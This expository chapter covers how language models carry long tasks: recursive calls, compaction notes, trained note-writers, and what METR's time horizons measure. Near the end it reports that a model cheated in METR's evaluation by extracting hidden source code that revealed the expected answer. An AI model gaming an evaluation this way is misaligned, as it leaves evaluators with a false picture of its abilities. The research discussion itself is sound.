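Most long tasks don't come with predefined steps. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) has the model divide the work itself. The harness stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment and gives the model only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that reads parts of the prompt, sends pieces to new calls and stores their answers. Because the code can loop, a few lines can send ten thousand documents to ten thousand calls, far more than the model could write out individually.

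The main tests used GPT-5 for the top-level call and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it. At depth 0, the model could run code but not make further calls. At depth 1, it could call an ordinary model, and at depth 3, those calls could make calls of their own. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Method | Questions about code, up to 4.2 million tokens | Research questions, 6 to 11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
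| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0, $0.13 | 0, too long | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

The answers to OOLONG's questions depend on nearly every line of the input, and in OOLONG-Pairs they depend on nearly every pair of entries. Summaries don't work for OOLONG-Pairs because any detail they drop could be needed for the answer.

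This is condition 4 because the model can run programs and keep results outside its window. The totals are therefore weak evidence of what it could do with text alone. Comparing depth 0 with depth 1 is more useful because the model has the code environment in both. On the first two tasks, code alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. On the two OOLONG tasks, the extra calls added 20 and 14 points. These tasks required judging the meaning of each line, and without calls the model fell back on searching for keywords.

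Costs were modest on average but hard to predict. The typical run cost less than a single GPT-5 call over the whole input, but a few runs in which the model kept struggling raised the average. Deeper recursion doesn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. The model often made syntax errors in its code, and letting the lower calls write code gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found similar problems with deeper recursion, including redundant calls, badly formatted answers and a sharp rise in token use.

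### What gets lost between calls

Some tasks depend on context that nobody has written down. Suppose a harness gives each page of a novel to a separate call for translation. A glossary can keep the names consistent, but only if someone thinks to include them. A joke on page 200 may rely on a choice of word on page 12. A single translator would remember that choice without having made a note, but the separate calls will probably lose the joke because neither has the other page in its context.

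Ought tested something similar with people in its relay programming experiment. Players worked on a programming problem for ten minutes each, then handed their code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. They solved some problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

Isolation can also help, because it removes misleading context as well as useful context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* gives the example of a question containing demographic details that might bias the answer. A call that contains only a factual subquestion leaves those details out.

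Even when every call does its part correctly, a short answer can leave out something the next call needs. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a simple case in which nine workers vote yes or no and report to three team leaders, who report to a supervisor. Suppose the right answer is yes and the three teams cast 3, 1 and 1 votes for it, a majority of five to four. If each leader passes up only the team's verdict, the supervisor receives one yes and two noes and gets the answer wrong. If each leader passes up the number of yes votes, which takes two bits instead of one, the supervisor always reaches the same verdict as a direct vote of all nine.

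The person or model that writes the questions therefore also has to decide the form of the answers. In the ball problem, each half has to return all five positions. If a call returned only "ball A is in box 1", its answer would be correct, but the last call could not place the other four balls.

### Who chooses the division

For short questions, current models seem able to choose the division themselves. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B divide questions that require several facts, and compared its divisions with human-checked reference versions. After a manual audit of 120 cases, it concludes that large models mostly don't need to be given the divisions. As its title suggests, though, a good division doesn't help a model that doesn't know the facts.

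Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER in which the model decides how to divide the task. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit pairs. Multiplication is an easy case because there is a well-known method for splitting it up.

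Zhang and colleagues ran tests on harder problems from LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning tasks with interdependent parts. They compared GPT-5.2 alone, GPT-5.2 as a recursive model that decided how to divide the work, and the same recursive model given hints on how to divide it.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Own division | Division with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
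| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Despite the overall improvement, the model did far worse in mathematics and computer science when it chose its own division than when it worked straight through the problem. The hints more than reversed this loss, so the model could solve many of the parts once it knew what they were. The large gains in logic and chess may be due in large part to the code environment, since a short program can keep track of a chessboard perfectly.

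On OOLONG, Zhang and colleagues found that models often recovered from a bad first attempt at dividing the task, but runs with a good first attempt did better overall. Including examples of earlier runs in the prompt improved the first attempt, even when they came from unrelated tasks.

Whether a division into parts is good also depends on which model will solve them. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trains one model to write small programs, freezes it, and then trains a second model to propose subgoals that the first can reach. A model that divides work for copies of itself would similarly need information about where its step accuracy starts to fall, which an experimenter can measure and put in the prompt.

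The benefit has been smaller in more realistic work. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits tasks among specialised agents with tools and saves successful agents for later use. The system solved 60.3% of 150 tasks, while two simpler systems with the same underlying model solved 49.3% and 57.3%. In a separate test on 50 tasks, it solved four fewer without the division of work and six fewer without the library of saved agents. Differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

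Some steps can't usefully be divided further. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a conventional program took over the choice of operation and target from a small model. The model had produced unreadable output in 51 of 88 cases, and with the program's help it produced none, though 13 answers were still wrong. But the program couldn't divide the task of naming an unlabelled shape from its description. On that task, the small models scored between 67% and 89%, and only much larger ones reached 100%.

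## Having the model rewrite its own prompt

When a call reaches its reliable length, the model can write notes on where the task stands, and the harness can start a new call from those notes. Replacing a long history with a shorter text in this way is called compaction. Each call continues where the last one stopped, so nobody has to divide the task in advance, but the model loses anything missing from the notes.

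### The basic loop

Compaction adds a trigger to the loop in condition 3, the rewritten prompt. The model works from the task and its current notes while the harness counts tokens. When the count reaches a threshold, the harness prompts the model to stop and write new notes, then starts a fresh call with only the task and those notes. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

A model trained to follow instructions needs only a short prompt to write the notes. A model that has only been pretrained would probably need a few examples of unfinished work followed by notes.

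The threshold has to be lower than the limit for the whole call, to leave room for the new notes. In one set-up, Belcak and colleagues used a limit of 16,000 tokens and a threshold of 12,000. If the task and the old notes take 2,000 tokens each, that leaves 8,000 for new work before the threshold, so a million tokens of work takes 125 cycles. If the old notes take 4,000, it takes 167 cycles.

Some models need more context than the 16,000-token limit allows. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, which an agent solves by editing the code so that hidden tests pass. Qwen 3 Coder Next, an open-weight model, solved 53.0% of them with its full history but only 3.6% with the limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it made little progress between compactions.

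Asking for longer notes may not produce them. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Cim, Topcu and colleagues had four open-weight models summarise histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The longest history was 48 times the length of the shortest, but its summary, at roughly 3,000 tokens, was only about three times as long as the shortest history's summary. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. The researchers suspect that the models learned a typical summary length in training.

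Summaries of the same history also varied more in length as the history grew. Over ten attempts by gpt-oss-120b, the standard deviation was 20% of the average length for a 4,000-token history and 69% for a 96,000-token history. To get notes that are longer and more consistent in length, the harness can cut the history into blocks, request a summary of each and join the results. The number of blocks then largely determines the length of the notes.

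### Choosing the moment

A token count usually triggers compaction. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. Compacting earlier keeps the context shorter, but the model has to write notes more often. In the paper's tests, writing notes took 26% to 44% of the total running time on average.

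Compacting at a set token count can also interrupt the model halfway through a calculation. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model choose when to compact. At regular intervals, their harness, SelfCompact, inserts a question about whether to compact, along with a short list of conditions. The model should compact if it has just settled part of the task or is converging on an answer, but not if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must quote the part of its work that supports its choice. If it chooses to continue, the harness deletes the question and the reply.

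In tests of four Qwen models on competition mathematics, average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.2 points higher with SelfCompact than with compaction every 16,000 tokens, depending on the model. Both methods used about the same number of tokens. The reported gains over no compaction were as high as 18.1 points, but that comparison is less useful because the model used about 93,000 tokens per question with SelfCompact and 16,000 without compaction.

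When compaction ran at fixed intervals, one model's answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times after compaction and from right to wrong 1,009 times. The model might have made some of these changes without compaction, just by working longer. Skipping compaction whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. A real harness can't do this because it doesn't know which answers are right, but the gap suggests that better timing could still improve accuracy a lot.

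Without the list of conditions, some models compacted at unhelpful moments and others hardly ever did. The researchers wrote one list for mathematics and another for web searches, so the method still depends on people who know what a finished part of the task looks like.

### A good note and a bad one

Suppose the four-block problem has the extra rule that no stack may be more than two blocks high. Red starts on blue, yellow starts on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The model has moved yellow to the table. It has then considered moving orange onto red and found that this would make a stack of three, because red is still on blue. If the harness asks for notes at this point, a good note would be:

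- Goal: orange on red, with no stack more than two blocks high.
- Done: yellow to the table.
- State now: red on blue; yellow; orange.
- Failed: orange onto red from this state, because it makes a stack of three.
- Decision: move red to the table first, so that orange and red make a stack of two.
- Next: red to the table, then orange onto red. Stop when orange is on red.

A bad note for the same moment would be:

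- Good progress so far. Yellow is out of the way, and orange and red are both clear. The only remaining step is to put orange on red.

The bad note is accurate about all three blocks it mentions, but a model that follows it will repeat the failed move. The model might notice the height limit if the harness also supplies the original task. Even then, it would have to work out that red is still on blue.

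Belcak and colleagues tried several kinds of notes and found that briefs for the remaining work did better than ordinary summaries. A summary tends to give every fact equal weight and to overemphasise whatever the history repeats. The best notes contained a nearly exact copy of the task, what the model was doing and intended to do next, the plan, and the conditions for finishing. They also included any facts needed for these, or where to find them. In their prompt for software tasks, the researchers ask for exact file paths and observed values, as well as failed approaches that the next call shouldn't repeat.

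Chen and colleagues give two examples of agents failing because their notes were incomplete or wrong. In one run, an agent searching for a first name had partly verified Tom and had two other candidates, Declan and Brian. The notes listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. In another run, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in a second. The instruction in the notes was to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Omissions like the one in the first run accounted for about 90% of the failures.

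Keeping the original task description outside the notes is an easy way to prevent errors like the second. The harness can copy it word for word into every prompt, which adds few tokens unless the description is very long. The model can then check its notes against this unchanged text.

### Short contexts on long tasks

Belcak and colleagues ran the loop on six benchmarks of long tasks, including software repair, command-line work, research questions and customer service. They set limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens per call. Compared with runs that kept the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

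They also tested a much stricter version on two of the benchmarks. In each call, the model received the task and the notes, took one action, received the result and rewrote the notes. The harness then discarded the call. Terminal-Bench, the second benchmark below, has 89 command-line tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens | One action per context |
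| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 88.8% | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 48.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 88.8% | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The single-action results are the most informative, because many of the other runs hardly tested compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with the full history stayed within about 18,000 tokens. On either benchmark, the typical run finished without compacting when the limit was 48,000 tokens, and compacted only once or twice when it was 16,000. With one action per context, the model had to rewrite its notes throughout the task, and accuracy still fell by at most 3.3 points.

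Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The largest gain on any benchmark, 5.6 points for Claude on Terminal-Bench, amounts to five tasks. A shorter context might also help by removing old mistakes that could lead to self-conditioning, but the study didn't test this.

Smaller models had more trouble. All five open-weight models in the study lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Qwen 3 Coder Next's accuracy collapsed, and the other four models lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points.

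The savings also depend on how providers set their prices. At list prices, running GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified cost $168 with the full history and $203 with a limit of 16,000 tokens, partly because the model wrote more under the limit. The researchers estimate that the $203 would fall to $41 if prices reflected the lower cost of serving short contexts.

### The files that stayed on disk

These tests fall under condition 4, so the model could still find the half-finished repair on disk in a new call after the harness discarded the conversation. The compaction prompt also specified which files would remain. The model could therefore use its notes as a guide to those files, so the results don't show that the notes alone would have been enough.

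This matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do with text alone, but it doesn't undermine the study's conclusion that agents can do without long contexts.

The results on FRAMES, one of the six benchmarks, are weak evidence that the files helped. It was the only benchmark on which both models lost accuracy at every limit, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Each FRAMES question requires information from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. The agent can search for an article again, but its conclusions survive only in the notes unless it saves them to a file.

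Two extra conditions would measure how much the files contribute. In the first, the harness keeps the files but gives each new call empty notes. If the agent still succeeds almost as often, it relies mostly on the files. In the second, the harness restores the original files at every compaction, so the model has to record its changes in the notes, where many repairs are short enough to fit.

### Notes as the only memory

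Mathematics and logic puzzles provide better evidence about working from text alone, because the model has no files to consult. Cao and Xie tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a budget of 32,000 generated tokens per problem. Each time the recent reasoning reached 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the last 128 tokens word for word and replaced the rest with notes of up to 512 tokens, written in a separate call to the same model.

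The table compares this with three other methods. One keeps the whole chain of reasoning. Another copies the first 100 tokens and about the last 4,000, without any notes. The third uses notes from a copy of the model that the researchers trained to write them. Zebra is a set of logic puzzles, Sokoban involves pushing boxes onto target squares, and Futoshiki is a number grid with inequality signs between some cells.

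| Task | Whole chain kept | Notes, no extra training | Raw text copied | Notes, trained writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 40.4% | 45.0% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| Zebra | 48.1% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 34.2% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

Without extra training, the model's notes improved accuracy on mathematics and Zebra but lowered it on Futoshiki and Sokoban. The drop on Futoshiki was 11 points, while copying raw text caused no drop. The poor quality of the notes was therefore probably the problem there, rather than the shortening itself, although the copied text was also much longer than the notes. Copying has a weakness on Sokoban, because the model often sets the coordinates and target squares early in its reasoning, and the copied ending frequently omitted them.

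The same study's test on a list of 64 multiplication problems shows more clearly what went wrong. When the solver continued from the last 256 tokens of its reasoning, replacing half of those tokens with an untrained model's notes changed its accuracy from 74.0% to 72.9%, so the notes were no better than the raw text. Only 51.8% of the notes stated which problems were done. One note looked like a complete multiplication problem, and the solver answered it and stopped, as if that were the whole task.

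### Checking notes before using them

Notes often contain things that the history doesn't. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) analysed notes that the widely used agent program OpenClaw produced on AppWorld, a test in which agents handle requests in simulated apps. A judge model estimated whether any of each entry's content came from the apps' output or from the previous notes.

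| Section of the notes | Entries without a source |
| --- | --- |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

The judge often failed to recognise a source, so the true shares are probably lower. In a separate check, about 91% of the entries without a source were correct, compared with 92% of the others.

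Still, of 35 failed runs, 29 failed because the agent followed a specific wrong entry in its notes, and 22 of those entries had no support in the apps' output. In a similar case from the main tests, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the notes recorded a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the line.

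Min and Chen had the harness delete every entry that the judge found unsupported. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of AppWorld tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% when the agent kept its full history. Scores rose by 2.1 to 7.1 points in the other three combinations of model and benchmark. The agent's own model was a less reliable judge, and using it lowered the score in three of the four combinations.

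The judge deleted many of the to-dos, which seems to conflict with the finding by Belcak and colleagues that good notes contain a plan. But the AppWorld tasks were fairly short and the original request always stayed in the agent's context, so the agent could easily work out the next step again. If it lost a plan that had taken thousands of tokens of searching to find, it would have much more work to redo.

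The method also doesn't suit a model that has only text. Nothing such a model works out has an outside source, so the judge would delete nearly all of its results. Having the model label each entry as a given fact, a conclusion or a plan, and keep enough of its working to check the conclusions, would work better.

Slipstream, the system from Chen and colleagues, checks the agent's notes in a way that would work without outside sources. While one call writes the notes, the agent continues for a few steps with its full history. A judge then compares the notes with those steps. If the agent used a fact or followed an intention that is missing from the notes, the system corrects them before the agent switches to them. The comparison is fair because the agent hadn't seen the notes when it took the steps.

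This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 points over ordinary compaction with two open-weight models. On SWE-bench Verified, 88% of the errors caused by bad notes became visible within three steps, about as long as it took to write the notes. The check can't detect the loss of a fact that the agent won't need until much later, and a long plan is likely to contain many such facts.

### Training a model to write notes

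All the methods so far leave the agent's weights unchanged, except for the trained note-writer in the table. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) began with a simple test of how much the notes could be improved. It kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that summarised the agent's history. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent scored 55.5% with notes from Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with notes from Qwen3-30B-A3B. The evaluations used 200 of the 500 problems, so the gap between the best and worst scores is about 13 problems and could be partly due to chance.

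They then trained models by reinforcement learning to write notes and do the task together. The only reward was for completing the task, and it applied to the notes as well as to the other steps. This avoids having to define a good note, but it makes it hard to tell how much an early note contributed to success. The method therefore reduces the credit for each stretch of text according to how much the model wrote afterwards, by multiplying it by

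λ^N

where N is the number of later tokens and λ is slightly below 1. If λ is 0.9999 and the model wrote another 20,000 tokens, for example, the stretch keeps about 14% of its credit.

After training, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 56.0%, 5.5 points more than the untrained model with compaction. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, gained 6.6 points and reached 66.4%. The training also covered the coding itself, so these gains can't be attributed to better notes alone. The method was also used in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model.

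Cao and Xie isolated the notes by training only the model that wrote them. They didn't use correct answers or a stronger model. Instead, they relied on the observation that the solver still reasons well when its context is short. The solver first wrote 4,096 tokens of reasoning on a problem and then eight different continuations. The researchers replaced most of the reasoning with candidate notes and measured how much less probable the solver now found the same continuations. For each token, the loss is

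ln(probability with the full reasoning) − ln(probability with the notes)

If a token has a probability of 80% with the full reasoning and 20% with the notes, the loss is ln(4), or about 1.39. Training rewards notes with a low average loss.

This rule alone would mostly teach the model to copy the end of the reasoning, because the next few words usually follow from the last few. The researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens that the solver couldn't predict well from the ending. If the solver gives the token in the example above a probability of 70% from the ending alone, the token's weight is ln(80/70), or 0.13. If the solver gives it 10%, the weight is ln(80/10), or 2.08. The reward therefore favours notes that preserve results from earlier in the reasoning.

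On the list of multiplications, training raised accuracy from 72.9% to 82.2%, and 90.0% of the notes now stated which problems were done. On competition mathematics, the clearest change was a drop in false entries. With the 4-billion-parameter models, the share of items in the notes that contradicted the reasoning or did not appear in it fell from 29.5% to 6.8%. The share of useful items the notes retained rose only from 22% to 27%.

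Making the notes shorter did not by itself improve accuracy. With a smaller model writing the notes, training raised accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 55.3% to 59.3%. When the reward depended only on staying within the length limit, the typical note shrank from about 500 tokens to 139, and accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Good notes may matter less when the model has a large token budget. When the budget was raised from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the trained model's notes no longer had an advantage on competition mathematics over those from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model. The solver may have had enough tokens to work out what the poorer notes left out. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, however, the trained model's notes were still better by 6.6 and 9.4 points.

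### Revising instructions and lessons

The notes discussed so far describe one task and are of little use once it ends. A model can also rewrite its prompt's instructions on how to work, to do better on the next attempt or a similar task.

Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the harness includes the text in the next prompt. Agentic Context Engineering, a newer method, maintains a playbook of advice for one kind of task. Min and Chen say it builds the playbook in small steps from the results of the model's actions, without changing the weights. They also mention ACON, which uses earlier runs to improve the instructions for writing notes.

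These methods need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The search for a system prompt that made Llama 4 a universal computer had ideal feedback, because a program could list every rule the model got wrong. A coding agent has test results, and a planner may have a validator. Without such feedback, the model may draw a lesson from a failed attempt that it has misjudged as a success.

Cao and Xie tested a related method, Reasoning Cache, in which the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right. The model made eight attempts at a problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, and after each one it wrote up to 2,048 tokens for the next attempt to start from. On competition mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.9% if it stopped at the first attempt it finished, and 52.2% if it made all eight. On Futoshiki, the extra attempts lowered its score from 49.9% to about 41%.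 It sometimes wrongly concluded that a puzzle had no solution and passed that conclusion on to later attempts. Later wrong answers also replaced correct ones.

A short program can check a completed Futoshiki grid, so a harness could have kept the first grid that passed. That would have stopped wrong answers from replacing right ones. It would also have made the harness part of the system that solves the puzzle.

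Even accurate text from earlier attempts may not help if every attempt fails for the same reason. On the multiplication list, a program wrote the text, listing every problem the model had answered and the answer it gave. But the model still became unreliable towards the end of the list in each attempt, and after eight attempts its accuracy on the last seven problems was only 28%. Its accuracy reached 80% in a single run when the harness regularly shortened its context and supplied trained notes.

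A lesson also has to be general enough for the next task. Suppose the model fails the ball problem. The lesson "write the step number on every line" would be useful for any list of rules, but "Rule 2 moves the ball in box 4 to box 3" is true only of the current rules and could mislead the model on the next problem. The experimenter should test each proposed lesson on new problems and keep it only if accuracy improves. This takes a lot of problems, because even with 200 in each condition, a rise from 50% to 55% could easily be luck.

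### What repeated rewriting does

Each time the model rewrites its notes from scratch, it can drop something. If it has a 98% chance of keeping a given fact in each rewrite, the chance that the fact survives n rewrites is 0.98^n, which is 55% after 30 rewrites and under 2% after 200. In practice, the model is more likely to drop facts it won't need for a long time than facts it uses constantly.

Cao and Xie describe two ways of updating notes. In roll mode, the model reads the old notes and the latest work and writes new notes covering both. In append mode, it summarises only the latest work, and the harness adds the summary to the earlier notes without changing them. Each fact then goes through only one summary, so its chance of being kept in the example stays at 98%. But the notes keep growing, and 100 summaries of 512 tokens each take up 51,200 tokens. For some tasks, the researchers kept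 only the first summary and the seven most recent ones, which limits the length but loses the middle of the history.

If the model rewrites its whole list of lessons after every task, it may drop a useful lesson because the latest task didn't need it. It is safer to have the model propose single changes, such as adding or deleting one lesson, while the harness copies the rest exactly. Old and mistaken lessons then stay until the model deletes them, so the list needs an occasional review against test results.

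Rewriting can also make an error permanent. A new call does not include the history that would show the error, so the model treats the notes as established. The check by Min and Chen only partly protects against this because it accepts the previous notes as a source, so an unsupported entry that passes the judge once will probably pass again.

Most unsupported entries in the OpenClaw notes didn't last long, though. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next set of notes, and 5.3% were still there three sets later. If each entry had the same chance of surviving every time, fewer than 1% would have lasted that long, so a few were much more persistent than the rest. The model also added about four new ones in every set of notes, so cleaning the notes once at the start of a long task would not be enough.

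An experimenter can measure both kinds of failure. The first set of notes should contain ten random facts that the model will need only at the end, and one deliberate error that it could detect by checking the original task. After 1, 5, 20 and 50 rewrites, a short program can count how many facts are unchanged and check whether the error remains. Comparing the results in roll mode and append mode shows how much of the loss comes from rewriting old notes.

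## Judging whether the model did the planning

A system that completes a long task usually combines a model with notes, files, a harness and perhaps a checker, so its success doesn't show which part did the planning. An experimenter can find out by running the same problems several times, adding one kind of help at a time and recording what each part contributed.

### Keeping a record of the help

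The record needs an entry for each of these:

- Plan: who chose the steps and their order.
- Decomposition: who split the work between calls.
- Memory: where earlier results stayed available, and who chose what to keep.
- Checking: who decided whether to accept a step or a plan.
- Feedback: what the model learned from outside about its progress during the run.

A validator that only scores the finished plan doesn't count as checking or feedback, because it can't affect the plan. In MAKER, by contrast, the harness checked each move by counting votes, and the experimenters supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposed the plan, but external programs checked it and gave feedback.

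The next step is to run the same new problems under the four conditions, which range from answering immediately to using files and tools. The model should have the same total number of tokens in every condition that allows written reasoning. Otherwise it may do better in a later condition only because it can write more.

Suppose a model must rearrange seven blocks, following a list of rules about which blocks may rest on which others. Seven blocks have 37,633 possible arrangements. The rules exclude many of these, but a model that searches may still have to track thousands. The results below are invented.

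| Run | Plan | Decomposition | Memory | Checking | Feedback | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Immediate answer | Model | None | Moves written so far | None | None | 1 of 50 |
| 2. Written reasoning | Model | None | Context window | Model | None | 9 of 50 |
| 3. Rewritten prompt | Model | Harness, at a token limit | Notes of 2,000 tokens | Model | None | 11 of 50 |
| 4a. Files only | Model | Harness, at a token limit | Notes and files | Model | None | 41 of 50 |
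| 4b. Files and programs | Program written by the model | Model | Notes and files | The same program | Program's output | 49 of 50 |

The difference between 9 and 11 could easily be luck, but the rise from 11 to 41 is too large for that. In run 4a, the model could save text under a name and retrieve it later, but it couldn't run anything. It still chose every step, so it did the planning itself, though it needed more memory than its notes could hold. These results would support the claim that the model can plan with an external memory, but not that it can plan reliably with text alone.

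If run 4a had also solved only 11 problems and run 4b had still solved 49, the program would have done the search. The model would deserve credit for writing the right program, which is a different skill from finding the plan.

Another run could repeat condition 3 with notes of 20,000 tokens. If the model then solved about 40 problems, the size of the notes was the obstacle, and files were only one way to overcome it.

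Removing one kind of help at a time can also mislead. If both the notes and a file contain the plan, deleting only one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The experimenter should therefore also delete both at once.

Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a model run a small shop, lacked such controls. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the shop was unprofitable in its first phase and did better in its second. But the second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles at once, so nobody can tell how much each one helped.

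### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of how AI models perform on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that tests them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

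METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on three-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 48-hour tasks.

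The time horizon differs from the horizon length used for the running sum, which counts steps. A 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many calls could share the work. Its typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The time horizon is therefore a better test of planning than the running sum, which requires no choices.

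*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the first four values below. METR added the last one in May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours |

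The recent values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them are long. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few tasks remain that could show where it would start to fail.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would reduce 12 hours to about 8, and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

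Another source of error is the measurement of how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had more skilled people do the harder tasks.

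Doubling the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

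### Why the time horizon doesn't settle the question

METR's agents work under condition 4. They act in a computer environment over many steps and use the results of their actions to decide what to try next. METR runs each model in a harness that supplies tools. It chooses the harness after trial runs on a separate set of tasks, then adjusts it to remove failures METR considers spurious. Most of the models in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* ran in the same basic harness, but METR changed it slightly for o1. Each time horizon therefore measures a model and its harness together.

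A model can even find the answer in its environment. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in its June evaluation than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs. Finding the answer in a hidden file may take some planning, but not the planning the task was meant to test.

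In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, points out that METR's graph doesn't show what caused the gains. He thinks much of the recent progress came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses, but the graph has no runs without tools to compare against. Tools can't explain all of the gains, though. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more planning problems than GPT-4.1, and neither model had tools.

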